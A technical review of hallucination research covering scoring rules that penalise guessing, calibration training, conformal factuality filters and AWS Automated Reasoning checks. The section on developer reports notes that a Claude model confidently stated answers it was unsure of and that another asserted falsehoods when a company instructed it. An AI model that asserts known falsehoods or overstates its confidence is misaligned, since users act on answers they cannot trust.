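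The argument holds only if δ is small, and pretraining tends to make it small. If the model gave too much probability to everything above the cutoff, scaling those probabilities down would fit the text better, and training would push the model in that direction. Kalai and colleagues call this a weak form of calibration, but it concerns the probabilities of texts, not the confidence figures a model gives for its answers.

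Facts mentioned only once do not explain all hallucinations. Models often invent references, even though books and articles are usually mentioned many times. Some errors come from the way models represent text. When asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten attempts, probably because it processes tokens rather than letters. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason in steps, spelled out the word and correctly counted one.

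Later training could teach a model to decline when it is likely to be wrong, but Kalai and colleagues argue that popular benchmarks reward guessing instead. Of the ten they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". On such a test, a guess that is right with probability p scores p points on average and declining scores zero, so even a wild guess raises the expected score. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini scored slightly higher for accuracy than GPT-5-mini, although more than three quarters of its answers were wrong and GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors by declining. Developers use these scores to choose data, training methods and models, so the models they release can also favor guessing.

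The mathematics of both parts is sound, but the claim about developers' incentives is harder to test. Kalai and colleagues show that the usual scores favour guessing. They do not measure how much less models would hallucinate if developers used other scores. There is some evidence that later training harms calibration in general. GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated after pretraining and much less so after reinforcement learning, a kind of training that makes highly rated outputs more likely.

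### A penalty for wrong answers

The penalty that Kalai and colleagues want each test question to state follows from the rule for acting on an uncertain answer. Let a right answer earn 1 point, "I don't know" 0 and a wrong answer −L. Answering then gains points on average when the chance of being right is above L/(1 + L). To make that threshold equal to a chosen t, set t = L/(1 + L) and solve for L:

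t + tL = L, so t = L(1 − t), and L = t/(1 − t).

A threshold of 50% requires a penalty of 1 point for a wrong answer, 75% requires 3, and 90% requires 9. Alternatively, a test with threshold t can award t points for declining and none for a wrong answer, which is easier to explain. If declining earns 0.75 points, a guess is worthwhile only when it is more than 75% likely to be right.

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (the version published in *Nature*), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested whether this would change which systems look best. They asked four models all 4,326 SimpleQA questions, then added a safeguard in which the model answers twice, compares its two answers and declines if they are inconsistent. The percentages below are calculated from the published scores and may be off by a point or two because of rounding.

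| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right with safeguard | Wrong with safeguard | Declined with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 1 | 61 | 9 | 30 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 7 | 42 | 14 | 44 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 4 | 36 | 15 | 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 33 | 34 | 20 | 46 |

The safeguard removed about two thirds of Gemini's errors, but Gemini's score would fall ten points on a leaderboard that counts only right answers. With a stated penalty of 1, the safeguard raised Gemini's score from 0.46 to 0.55, and it also helped the other three models. The models declined more often as the stated threshold rose, though not often enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so a program that always declined would have scored higher.

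Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely state a threshold, so a test that states one may not show how a model behaves in ordinary use. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) avoids this problem by hiding the penalty. It puts plain questions to commercial retrieval products and subtracts 4 points for each wrong answer, which corresponds to a threshold of 80%. This measures what customers get, but a developer can fairly object that nobody told the product to aim for 80%. Kalai and colleagues state the penalty to avoid that dispute. Their scheme also treats all errors as equally serious, and it makes no allowance for a tentative answer such as "I would guess 1998".

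A more practical objection is that models may not follow the threshold. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 75%, adding an instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that instruction, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one percentage point. Without it, the same increase reduced abstention by 5.5 points. Some models declined questions at a low threshold and answered them at a higher one, which is inconsistent if their confidence stays the same.

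Moon also told the models how likely a proposed answer was to be right, so they only had to compare that number with the threshold. They averaged 0.04 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly. Small models may be bad at this, since the larger ones that Kalai and colleagues tested did respond to the threshold. But Moon's results show that a high abstention rate can be a reaction to the wording of the instructions, so a test has to vary the threshold to find out whether a model is responding to it.

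Models also differ widely in how often they decline to answer when allowed to. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* tested 57 models on 200 invented species of microbe and allowed the answer "NA" for unknown ones. GPT-5 nano recognised 99.5% of the names as unknown and GPT-5 97.5%, while Llama 3.2 3B made up information about 92% of them.

Software outside the model could apply the threshold instead. Moon used questions with known answers to convert P(True) into a probability, then had a program decline to answer whenever that probability was below the threshold. This guarantees that raising the threshold never makes the system answer more questions. The method scored better than the "I abstain" instruction at a threshold of 50%, but worse at 75% when Moon had fitted the conversion on one set of trivia questions and used it on another.

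Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense want calibration scores reported beside benchmark results. A benchmark could also apply a penalty, which puts more pressure on developers than the scores do because it changes the ranking.

### Training for calibrated confidence

Developers can penalize wrong answers during training as well as testing, but a fixed penalty teaches a model only one confidence threshold for answering. For example, TruthRL subtracts one point for a wrong answer, so a model scores better on average by answering whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right. That threshold may be suitable for trivia but too low for questions about drug doses. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes training a single model to follow whatever threshold the question states, and reports competitive calibration with little loss of general ability.

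Moon's own attempt with the open model OLMo 3 7B was less successful. After training on two thresholds, the model did not follow others consistently. After training on four, it answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, but it still failed a test that Moon had specified in advance.

Another approach rewards the number that the model states. If z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the stated confidence, the reward is

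R = z − (c − z)².

A right answer at 90% confidence earns 1 − 0.01 = 0.99, and a wrong one earns −0.81. At 50% confidence, the rewards are 0.75 and −0.25. If the answer is right with probability p, the average reward is highest when the stated confidence c equals p, so overstating or understating confidence lowers it. That maximum is p², so the model also gets a higher average reward by giving the answer most likely to be right. Without the first z in the formula, the model could give an obviously wrong answer with 0% confidence and receive no penalty.

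This reward is closely related to the penalty for wrong answers. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives it by averaging over all possible thresholds. Suppose a system earns 1 point for a right answer, t for declining and 0 for a wrong answer, and that it answers whenever c is above t. It then earns z for thresholds below c and t for thresholds above c. The average over all thresholds from 0 to 1 is

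cz + (1 − c²)/2 = ½(1 + z − (c − z)²),

which is half of R plus a constant. A model trained on R is therefore learning to do well at every threshold at once, and the user or the software can choose one later.

In practice the training can stall, because reinforcement learning can reward only what a model already produces at least occasionally. If a model almost never states 30% confidence, it gets almost no chance to learn when 30% is right. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) examined three open models before such training and found that fewer than 5% of their stated confidences were below 50%. High confidence was common even for wrong answers.

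When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with this reward, its calibration error fell but its AUROC did not rise. The model had mainly shifted its usual high confidence towards its average accuracy. Between an easier and a harder set of mathematics problems, its accuracy dropped by 39.1% but its average confidence by only 9.7%. Its confidence was therefore close to constant, which doesn't help anyone choose which answers to check.

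To fix this, Wang and colleagues first show the model a wide range of confidences. For each training question, they sample 50 answers and give each one a target confidence halfway between the success rate on that question and the answer's own score, which is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If 20 of the 50 are right, the success rate is 0.4, so the right answers get a target of 0.7 and the wrong ones 0.2. The model then trains on equal numbers of examples for each target. It learns the confidence from all the answers but the reasoning only from the right ones, so it doesn't learn to imitate mistakes. They report that adding this step improved calibration and ranking for five training methods across 16 benchmarks, while accuracy stayed similar.

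### What developers report about current models

Developers' own documents show that newer models still make more errors when they decline fewer questions. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, compared Claude Mythos 5.1 with its predecessor, Mythos 5, on factual questions without web search, and found that the newer model declined less often. Mythos 5.1 gave more right answers, so it would have scored higher on a test that counts only those, but it also gave more wrong answers, and its net score was slightly lower.

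OpenAI's revised hallucination rate of 2% for GPT-6 Astra is hard to compare with such results. A hallucination rate can fall because a model knows more or because it declines to answer more often. According to Fortune, OpenAI states in a note on the launch post that the evaluation scores are the best the model achieved at any effort setting, so a customer using a cheaper setting may get worse results. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Fortune that the model's system card, the technical document published with it, does not always properly explain how OpenAI ran its tests.

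Anthropic also reports that Claude Sonnet 5 hallucinates markedly less than Sonnet 4.6. But a model that hallucinates less may still misstate its confidence. Anthropic found "a surprising number of cases" in which Claude Opus 5 confidently stated an answer it was unsure of. Mythos 5.1 was also more willing than other recent Claude models to assert something false when a company instructed it to and the harm seemed low. In such cases, a better internal estimate of whether an answer is correct would not help the user, because the model's answer does not reflect that estimate.

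## Conformal factuality: deleting claims to meet a chosen error rate

A badly calibrated confidence score can still be useful if somebody has checked enough past answers to know how high it has to be. Conformal prediction is a statistical method for finding this cutoff. The user chooses an error rate, such as 10%, and the method uses the checked answers to set a cutoff that provably meets it. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, applied this to free text. Their program deletes doubtful claims from a language model's answers so that, for a 10% error rate, everything left is true in at least 90% of cases.

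### From sets of answers to vaguer answers

Conformal prediction normally gives a set of possible answers instead of a single one. On a multiple-choice question it might return "B or C". At an error rate of 10%, sets like this contain the right option at least 90% of the time. Returning a set doesn't work for open questions, because nobody can list all the possible answers.

Mohri and Hashimoto solved this by treating a vague statement as the set of all more specific statements that entail it. For "Abraham Lincoln was born in Kentucky", the set includes the correct statement that he was born at Sinking Spring Farm in Hodgenville, Kentucky. The vague statement is true if its set contains the truth. Making an answer vaguer enlarges the set, just as adding option C does on a multiple-choice question, so the same mathematics applies. A simple way to make a long answer vaguer is to delete some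 of its claims.

### Finding the cutoff

The method needs calibration questions, which are questions whose answers somebody has checked claim by claim. It then works as follows.

1. A language model answers each calibration question, and a program splits the answers into claims.
2. The program scores each claim, with higher scores for claims that seem more likely to be true. Mohri and Hashimoto mainly counted how many of five further answers repeated the claim, but any score will do.
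3. For each question, the program finds the lowest threshold above which all claims are true. This is the score of the highest-scoring false claim, or zero if no claim is false.
4. The program sorts the thresholds of the n questions from smallest to largest. For an error rate α, the cutoff is the threshold at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
5. When a new question arrives, the program deletes every claim that does not score above the cutoff, and a language model joins the remaining claims into a text.

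With 99 calibration questions and an error rate of 10%, the position is 100 × 0.9, so the cutoff is the 90th smallest threshold.

For a smaller example, suppose an airline has checked its assistant's answers to nine questions.

| Question | Scores of true claims | Scores of false claims | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90, 0.75, 0.40 | none | 0 |
| 2 | 0.95, 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.80, 0.60 | 0.25, 0.10 | 0.25 |
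| 4 | 0.85, 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 0.90, 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 6 | 0.75, 0.70 | 0.50, 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 7 | 0.88 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| 8 | 0.92, 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| 9 | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

If the airline accepts an error rate of 20%, the position is 10 × 0.8 = 8, and the eighth smallest threshold is 0.66. On the nine checked answers, this cutoff deletes nine of the ten false claims but also six of the 17 true ones. It fails on question 9, where it keeps the false claim and deletes the true one.

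Now a customer asks about changing a flight. The assistant's answer contains four claims: the fare allows one free date change (0.91), the customer must ask before departure (0.78), the airline refunds any difference in price (0.62), and the refund takes seven days (0.40). The program keeps the first two and deletes the others.

At an error rate of 10%, the position is 9 and the cutoff rises to 0.86, so the customer sees only the first claim. On the checked answers, this cutoff keeps five of the 17 true claims and leaves four of the nine answers empty. An error rate of 5% would require the tenth smallest of nine thresholds, which doesn't exist, so the program would have to delete everything. The airline would need at least 19 checked questions for a 5% error rate, and at least 99 for 1%.

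### Why the guarantee holds

The proof assumes exchangeability, meaning that the new question could equally well have been any of the calibration questions. In the example, all orderings of the ten questions, nine old and one new, must be equally likely. Drawing all ten at random from the same stream of customer questions would satisfy this assumption.

The new question also has a threshold, although nobody knows it because nobody has checked the answer. If the cutoff is at least as high as this threshold, the program deletes every false claim. Since the cutoff is the eighth smallest of the nine known thresholds, this happens whenever the new threshold is among the eight smallest of all ten. Under exchangeability, the new threshold is equally likely to have any of the ten ranks, so the probability is 8/10. (This assumes no ties, which the program can break by adding a little random noise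 to the scores.)

With 99 calibration questions and the 90th smallest threshold as the cutoff, the same argument gives a probability of 90/100. In general, the probability is the cutoff's position divided by n + 1. Rounding the position up to a whole number makes the probability at least 1 − α, and it exceeds 1 − α by less than 1/(n + 1).

The guarantee holds even if the scores are random, but the program would then delete true claims as readily as false ones. Better scores let the program keep more true claims. False claims that a model repeats every time are especially harmful, because they get top scores when the program scores claims by counting repetitions. A few of them among the calibration questions can raise the cutoff for every future answer.

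The guarantee also averages over possible sets of calibration questions, but a company normally has only one set. If its questions are unusually easy, its cutoff will be too low for all later answers. With 99 independently drawn questions and a 10% error rate, the long-run share of answers without false claims averages 90% across sets, with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. When Mohri and Hashimoto calibrated on 25 questions at a time, their measured results had a standard deviation of about 9 points.

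### The first results

Mohri and Hashimoto tested their method on GPT-4, using 50 requests for biographies, 50 questions that people had typed into Google and 50 mathematics problems. They labelled the claims by hand because they had found many errors in earlier labels by crowd workers. They then repeatedly split each set of 50 at random, calibrating on one half and testing on the other.

The share of fully correct answers rose from 30% to 80% on biographies, from 78% to 93% on the Google questions and from 75% to 95% on mathematics. The gain on biographies required deleting about half of the claims. For example, the filter removed a date of birth and three nominations for a literary award from GPT-4's biography of the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy, but kept the newspaper he wrote for, his books and his teaching. A gain of about 15 percentage points required deleting roughly a quarter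 of the claims on the Google questions and about a tenth on mathematics.

These figures come from GPT-4, which is long out of date, and from a small sample of 50 questions per task. But they showed that the method could work on ordinary text with very little manual checking.

### Empty answers count as correct

An answer with no claims contains no false claims, so the guarantee counts it as correct. A program that deleted every claim from every answer would have an error rate of zero. The overall rate therefore needs to be split into two parts:

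share without false claims = share empty + share not empty × share of non-empty answers without false claims.

Two experiments by Rehman and Yeh (2026) show how much this matters. In *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, they tested GPT-4o-mini and a small Llama model that could search Wikipedia up to three times before answering. In *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, they then tested GPT-6 Luna and the same Llama model, and let the models decide when to stop searching. The table gives the results, in percent, of the two OpenAI models on questions typed into Google. "Supported" means that every remaining claim had support.

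| Target | GPT-6 Luna: not empty | Supported, if not empty | GPT-4o-mini: not empty | Supported, if not empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 79 | 78 | 65 | 70 |
| 85 | 63 | 82 | 46 | 74 |
| 90 | 51 | 85 | 32 | 74 |
| 92.5 | 36 | 86 | 21 | 73 |
| 95 | 17 | 89 | 10 | 72 |

At the 95% target, GPT-4o-mini met the guarantee, with 96% of answers free of unsupported claims. But nine in ten answers were empty, and more than a quarter of the rest still contained an unsupported claim. Raising the target from 85% to 95% emptied almost four fifths of the answers that had still contained claims, and those that remained were no more reliable.

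The filter raised the share of GPT-6 Luna's remaining answers that were fully supported, but it left most answers empty. Without the filter, about 65 of every 100 answers were fully supported and 35 were not. With a 95% target, about 15 were fully supported, 2 were not and 83 were empty. The filter emptied fewer answers on trivia questions, where 51% of GPT-6 Luna's answers remained and 96% of those were fully supported, compared with 85% before filtering.

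Part of the problem was that the experiments were small. Each used 60 questions per collection, 30 of them for calibration. With 30 calibration questions, a 95% target uses the highest of the 30 thresholds, so a single false claim with a high score determines the cutoff for every answer. The score was also crude. It measured how closely a claim resembled a retrieved passage in meaning, and how closely the passage resembled the search query. A claim with the wrong date may closely resemble the right passage. A larger calibration set and a better score would probably save many answers, though the results don't show how many.

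In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how many answers were empty and whether the remaining claims were enough to answer the question, since an answer that isn't empty may still be useless. They tested many ways of scoring claims on biographies, mathematics and Google questions. On biographies, few true claims survived at high factuality targets with any of the scores. Larger language models were not consistently better at scoring, and a small model trained to recognise entailment did at least as well as they did on biographies.

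Deleting claims works particularly badly when they depend on one another. A mathematical solution with its third step missing is of little use, even if the other steps are correct. A language model can fill the gap when it joins the remaining claims, but the claim it adds may be false. The proof assumes that joining the claims neither adds nor removes any.

*Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by choosing among whole answers. Its program scores each claim, assuming the earlier ones are correct, and multiplies these scores to score the whole answer. It then samples several answers and chooses at random from those above a calibrated cutoff and the option to abstain, which is always included. On biographies and mathematics problems, this kept errors at the chosen level and gave more useful answers than deleting claims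 did. The method only works if the model sometimes writes an answer that passes, so it can't help much with questions beyond the model's ability.

### What "true" means here

Under the guarantee, a claim counts as true if the chosen reference supports it, even if the reference is wrong. The reference might be a Wikipedia page, a company's rules or everything a checker can find through Google.

The guarantee also depends on the person or program that checks answers against the reference. A person can check 150 answers by hand, but later studies had thousands to check and mostly used language models. Chen and colleagues compared their automatic judge, GPT-5 nano, with two graduate students on 200 claims. The judge agreed with one student on 76.5% of the claims and with the other on 77%, while the students agreed with each other on 73%. Chen and colleagues took this as evidence that the judge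 was about as good as a person. But when judges disagree this often, a careful reader may not accept an answer that such an experiment counts as fully correct.

Deleting claims can make an answer misleading even if every remaining claim is true. For example, a program might keep the claim that bereaved passengers qualify for a lower fare but delete the claim that they must apply before travelling. The airline's page supports everything that remains, but a passenger like Jake Moffatt could still apply too late.

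### Errors that cluster in one topic

A 90% guarantee is an average over all questions, so a system can meet it by being right every time on nine equally common topics and wrong every time on the tenth. *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (Cherian, Gibbs and Candès, 2024) found a milder form of this in GPT-3.5-Turbo's short biographies of 8,516 people. After Mohri and Hashimoto's filter was applied, errors were more common in biographies of people whose Wikipedia pages had few readers. The model had probably seen less about these people in training.

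The simplest remedy is to calibrate a separate cutoff for each topic. The proof then applies within each topic, but every topic needs its own calibration questions, and a question may belong to more than one topic. Cherian and colleagues instead fit a single formula that sets the cutoff from features of the question, such as its medical field or where it came from. The guarantee then holds for every group the developer built into the formula, even if they overlap. On the biographies, this method kept more claims about well-known people and fewer about obscure ones. Without further assumptions, no method can extend the guarantee to every individual question unless it deletes so much that the answers become useless.

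Cherian and colleagues also let the error rate vary between questions. In one example, GPT-3.5-Turbo answered a question about how often people need a shingles vaccine. A 90% guarantee that no false claims remained required deleting nearly the whole answer, but a 63% guarantee allowed nearly all of it to stay. Their method uses part of the data to learn the level of guarantee at which each answer can keep at least 70% of its claims. It uses the rest to calibrate these levels so that, for example, among answers labelled 70% to 80%, between 70% and 80% contain no false claims. The levels on medical questions ranged from about 50% to 85%.

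This gives the reader a calibrated probability that every claim in the answer is supported, backed by a proof that also covers the chosen groups. The answer stays readable because the guarantee is weaker. At 63%, more than a third of such answers contain at least one unsupported claim, which is a lot for medical advice.

Better scores can preserve more claims without weakening the guarantee. Cherian and colleagues trained a weighted combination of four existing scores to keep as many claims as possible. At a fixed level of 90%, this raised the share of claims kept on medical questions from 24% to 39%. The scores were less informative on biographies, so the researchers relaxed the goal to at most three false claims per biography.

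Both changes require much more data than Mohri and Hashimoto used. The medical experiment used 2,354 questions for calibration. GPT-3.5-Turbo judged the claims against reference answers, many of which a language model had written.

The formula also requires the developer to decide in advance which groups matter. In *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*, Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026) remove this requirement by training a small network to predict a suitable threshold from the meaning of the question. The training uses half of the method's data or a little less. The program divides each claim's score by the predicted threshold, which puts easy and hard questions on a common scale, and then calibrates a single cutoff on the remaining data. The average guarantee holds even if the network predicts badly, because the network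 was not trained on the questions used to calibrate the cutoff.

The table shows their results for the model Gemma 3 12B on eight topics, with a target of 80%.

| Topic | Fully correct, original method | Fully correct, adaptive | Claims deleted, original method | Claims deleted, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artworks | 65% | 81% | 81% | 89% |
| Events | 74% | 78% | 79% | 81% |
| Biographies | 75% | 80% | 80% | 83% |
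| Landmarks | 80% | 79% | 81% | 79% |
| Inventions | 86% | 80% | 88% | 83% |
| Books | 86% | 81% | 84% | 80% |
| Cities | 86% | 81% | 87% | 84% |
| Movies | 88% | 80% | 85% | 81% |

With the original method, more than a third of the answers about artworks contained a false claim, compared with an eighth of those about movies. The adaptive method brought the error rate for every topic to within about two percentage points of the target. It deleted more claims about artworks and fewer about movies, without deleting more overall.

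The improvement by topic was seen in experiments, but the proof still covers only the average. Both methods deleted about four fifths of the correct claims to reach a target of only 80%. Separate cutoffs for each topic came even closer to the target, so a company that can reliably sort its questions by topic and has enough data may not need the network.

### When new cases differ from the checked ones

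Distribution shift breaks exchangeability, so the guarantee may no longer hold. The formula still gives a cutoff, and the output contains no sign that the guarantee has lapsed.

Chen and colleagues tested what happens when the calibration data come from a different model. They set cutoffs for smaller open models using the 50 checked answers per task from Mohri and Hashimoto's experiments, all written by GPT-4. For comparison, they also calibrated on 50 answers from the model they were testing. Calibrating on GPT-4's answers could push the share of fully correct answers below the target, especially at high targets and most clearly on mathematics. Some entailment scores seemed to withstand the change with Qwen3-4B, but using them deleted many more true claims, and their advantage was inconsistent for Llama and SmolLM2 models.

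They also replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims in the test answers with plausible false ones. A language model altered each claim, and they kept the altered version only if the model judged that it could have written that version itself. Correctness dropped sharply as the share of altered claims rose, because a single false claim makes an answer incorrect. If the scores could not distinguish altered claims from the originals, an answer that kept four claims would remain fully correct with a probability of 0.9⁴, or 66%, when a tenth were altered, and 32% when a quarter were.

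Adding similar false claims to the calibration data restored the guarantee, but only when their share was at least as high as in the test. With 25% false claims in the test answers and 10% in the calibration data, the method still missed its target. Matching the two shares raised the cutoff so far that many more answers were empty, and a developer wouldn't know the right share in advance. This test was deliberately harsh. Ordinary use rarely involves a sudden increase in convincing false claims, but an attacker could cause one by planting false documents.

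Far less visible changes can also break the calibration. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) kept the questions and the trained models the same and varied only quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely, and temperature, which controls how strongly the model favours its most likely outputs. After calibration, a company may change the quantization to save memory or handle more requests. The temperature may change with the system's defaults, the company's policies or a user control.

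Their audit used multiple-choice and classification tasks, where the method returns a set of options instead of deleting claims. The target was for 90% of the sets to contain the right answer. They ran eight small models at three levels of precision and four temperatures, for 12 combinations of settings. The table shows the average results when the models ran with 4-bit numbers at a temperature of 0.5. The last two columns give the average and worst results when calibration used one of the other 11 combinations.

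| Task | Same settings | Other settings, average | Other settings, worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (hard exam questions) | 90.2% | 63.9% | 50.8% |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 91.2% | 82.7% | 78.9% |
| DBpedia-14 (sorting texts by subject) | 90.1% | 86.3% | 82.7% |

An example with two options shows how temperature causes this. Suppose a model gives option A a probability of 0.6 and option B 0.4 at a temperature of 1, and calibration has set the cutoff at 0.35, so the set includes every option above that. The set then contains both. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1, which gives 0.69 and 0.31. Option B drops out, so if B was right, the set no longer contains the correct answer. The model itself has not changed, but the cutoff calibrated at a temperature of 1 no longer fits its probabilities.

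The audit did not test claim deletion, but the same thing could easily happen there. A model's repeated answers agree more often at a lower temperature, so a method that scores claims by counting repetitions would give false claims higher scores, and more of them would pass the old cutoff. The size of the effect is hard to predict. The settings made little difference on average on a fourth task, choosing actions on a phone, and some models were much more sensitive than others on DBpedia-14.

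Doula and Mühlhäuser also tested calibrating separately for every combination of settings and using the most cautious cutoff. This restored the target in nearly all cases but made the sets larger. The equivalent in claim deletion would be deleting more text. The method also protects only against settings the developer thought to include.

If the mix of questions has changed, the developer can give more weight to calibration questions that resemble the new ones. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a way to do this using a batch of new questions that nobody has answered or checked. It also reduces the influence of the old data, which makes the result more cautious. An airline could use this method if it started receiving many more questions about lost luggage. The method would not help after a change in refund policy, because customers would ask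 the same questions and only the correct answers would change.

When policies, models or settings change, the airline needs newly checked answers. It can recalibrate after each change it knows about, but it may not hear of every change if it rents its model from another company. Regularly checking a random sample of recent answers would help reveal when the error rate has risen, and the airline can use the same checked answers to set a new cutoff.

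## Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks: testing answers against written rules

When a company's own rules settle a question, software can check each answer by logical deduction instead of estimating how often answers are wrong. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, sells a service for this called Automated Reasoning checks. AWS announced it in December 2024 and had released it to all customers by August 2025. A language model turns a policy document into logical rules, which people test and correct. The service then translates each chatbot answer into the same logic. A solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical statements can all be true together, determines whether the answer follows from the rules. If Air Canada had encoded its refund rules this way, it could have caught the false promise its chatbot made to Jake Moffatt.

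Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025) described the method in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*. A later version is by An, Bayless and colleagues, all but one of them at AWS.

### From a handbook to logical rules

Suppose an employee handbook contains two sentences: "Full-time employees with at least 12 months' service qualify for parental leave. Nobody with less than 12 months' service qualifies." The language model should find three variables here, namely whether the employee works full-time, the months of service, and whether the employee qualifies. It then writes two rules:

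```
(=> (and isFullTime (>= tenureMonths 12)) qualifies)
(=> (< tenureMonths 12) (not qualifies))
```

The symbol `=>` means "if the first part is true, so is the second". Each variable also has a description in plain English, which language models use to translate questions and answers. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* calls these descriptions the most important factor in translation accuracy. If the description of `tenureMonths` is only "how long the employee has worked", a model may fail to convert "two years" into 24.

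For longer documents, the service translates one passage at a time, merges variables that seem to mean the same thing and combines the rules. In a test by An and colleagues, a 274-page document produced 1,968 variables and 1,467 rules, far more than most people could review carefully.

To help with this review, the service displays the rules in simple English built from templates, so that no language model can distort them. It warns about unused variables and contradictory rules, and a "fidelity report" links each rule to the sentences it came from. Users can enter a question and answer along with the verdict they expect. They can also have the solver generate situations that the rules allow, and mark any that should not be possible. For the leave policy, it might generate a situation in which a part-time employee with 30 months' service qualifies. If the company never meant part-time staff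 to qualify, this shows that a rule is missing.

### Three answers about parental leave

For each chatbot answer, language models separate the premises, which are the facts of the case, from the claim to be tested. The solver then searches for a situation that fits the rules and premises in which the claim is true, and for another in which it is false.

| Employee's question | Chatbot's answer | Premises | Can the claim be true? | Can it be false? | Verdict |
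|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I'm full-time and have been here 18 months. Do I qualify? | Yes | Full-time, 18 months | Yes | No | Valid |
| I'm full-time and started three months ago. Do I qualify? | Yes | Full-time, 3 months | No | Yes | Invalid |
| I've been here two years. Do I qualify? | Yes | 24 months | Yes | Yes, if part-time | Satisfiable |

In the first case, the first rule proves the answer because it allows no situation in which the claim is false. In the third, the service returns one situation where the claim is true and one where it is false, which shows that the answer depends on working full-time. The chatbot can then change its answer to "Yes, if you work full-time", which is valid.

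The second answer is invalid only because of the second rule. The first rule states who qualifies but doesn't exclude anyone, so under that rule alone the answer would be satisfiable. Ordinary language often leaves such exclusions unstated. AWS's *Validate your Automated Reasoning policy test results* gives the example policy "Employees with 1+ year of service get parental leave" and treats an answer granting leave after three months as invalid. That verdict is right only if the sentence is translated as "only employees with a year or more", a restriction most readers would assume although the sentence doesn't state it.

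The verdict is "impossible" when the premises conflict with each other or with the rules, so the claim can be neither true nor false. An and colleagues ran into this with Ryanair's refund policy. An early sentence in the policy denied refunds to anyone who didn't travel on a flight that operated, but a later passage granted them to passengers who were denied boarding. The language model had encoded both as rules without exceptions, so a passenger denied boarding on a flight that operated was both entitled and not entitled to a refund. The verdict pointed to the two rules, and a person could then add the exception.

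The solver is most useful when conditions interact. In another of An and colleagues' examples, a chatbot wrongly tells a senior that $35.40 is not enough to enter a park in the low season. After a 40% senior discount, a $10 fee and 10% tax, the $37.50 low-season price comes to $35.75. But visitors can also buy credit at 60 cents on the dollar and use it for up to half of the price, although the senior discount then falls to 25%. Buying $15 of credit for $9 brings the total down to $35.34. The solver found this combination, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, both now old, judged the chatbot's answer correct.

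### When translations disagree

The solver can check only the translation it receives. To catch bad translations, the service uses several language models to translate each question and answer independently (three in An and colleagues' tests). The solver compares the translations by meaning, so two formulas written differently can still match. The confidence of a translation is the share of translations that agree with it.

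Suppose a full-time employee writes, "I worked here for eight months, left, and came back nine months ago", and the chatbot replies that the employee qualifies. Two models might translate this as nine months of service and the third as 17. The answer is invalid under the nine-month reading, which has a confidence of 2/3, and valid under the 17-month reading, which has a confidence of 1/3. By default all three translations must agree, so the verdict is "translation ambiguous", and the service returns both readings and a situation in which they differ. If the company lowers the threshold to 0.6, the service returns a verdict of "invalid" for the nine-month reading and still reports the disagreement.

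A clearer description of the variable could prevent this, for example by specifying continuous service. But somebody would first have to decide whether earlier service counts, and the handbook may not settle that.

A confidence of 1.0 means that all the translations agree, but they can still be wrong because three models can make the same translation error. Semantic entropy similarly fails to detect an error that a model makes every time.

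### What the 99% counts

Bayless and colleagues reported that their method "exceeds 99% soundness". They measured soundness as 1 minus the share of all the system's decisions in which it approved a wrong answer as valid. In logic, by contrast, a sound method never proves anything that doesn't follow from its premises.

An and colleagues started from ConditionalQA, a public collection of questions about policy documents whose answers often hold only under certain conditions. They used 377 correct answers and 186 that should not pass, most of which they made by altering correct ones, for example by removing a necessary condition or reversing a yes or no. The system judged all 563 answers three times, for a total of 1,689 decisions, using rules that no person had corrected.

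| Method | Soundness | Approvals that were right | Correct answers approved | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS, all three translations agree | 99.4% | 94.4% | 14.9% | 10 |
| AWS, two of three agree | 99.2% | 93.2% | 16.9% | 14 |
| AWS, one translation | 98.4% | 92.2% | 28.0% | 27 |
| Language model as judge, three unanimous votes | 98.2% | 92.4% | 32.4% | 30 |
| Language model as judge, one vote with extended reasoning | 97.1% | 92.7% | 55.0% | 49 |
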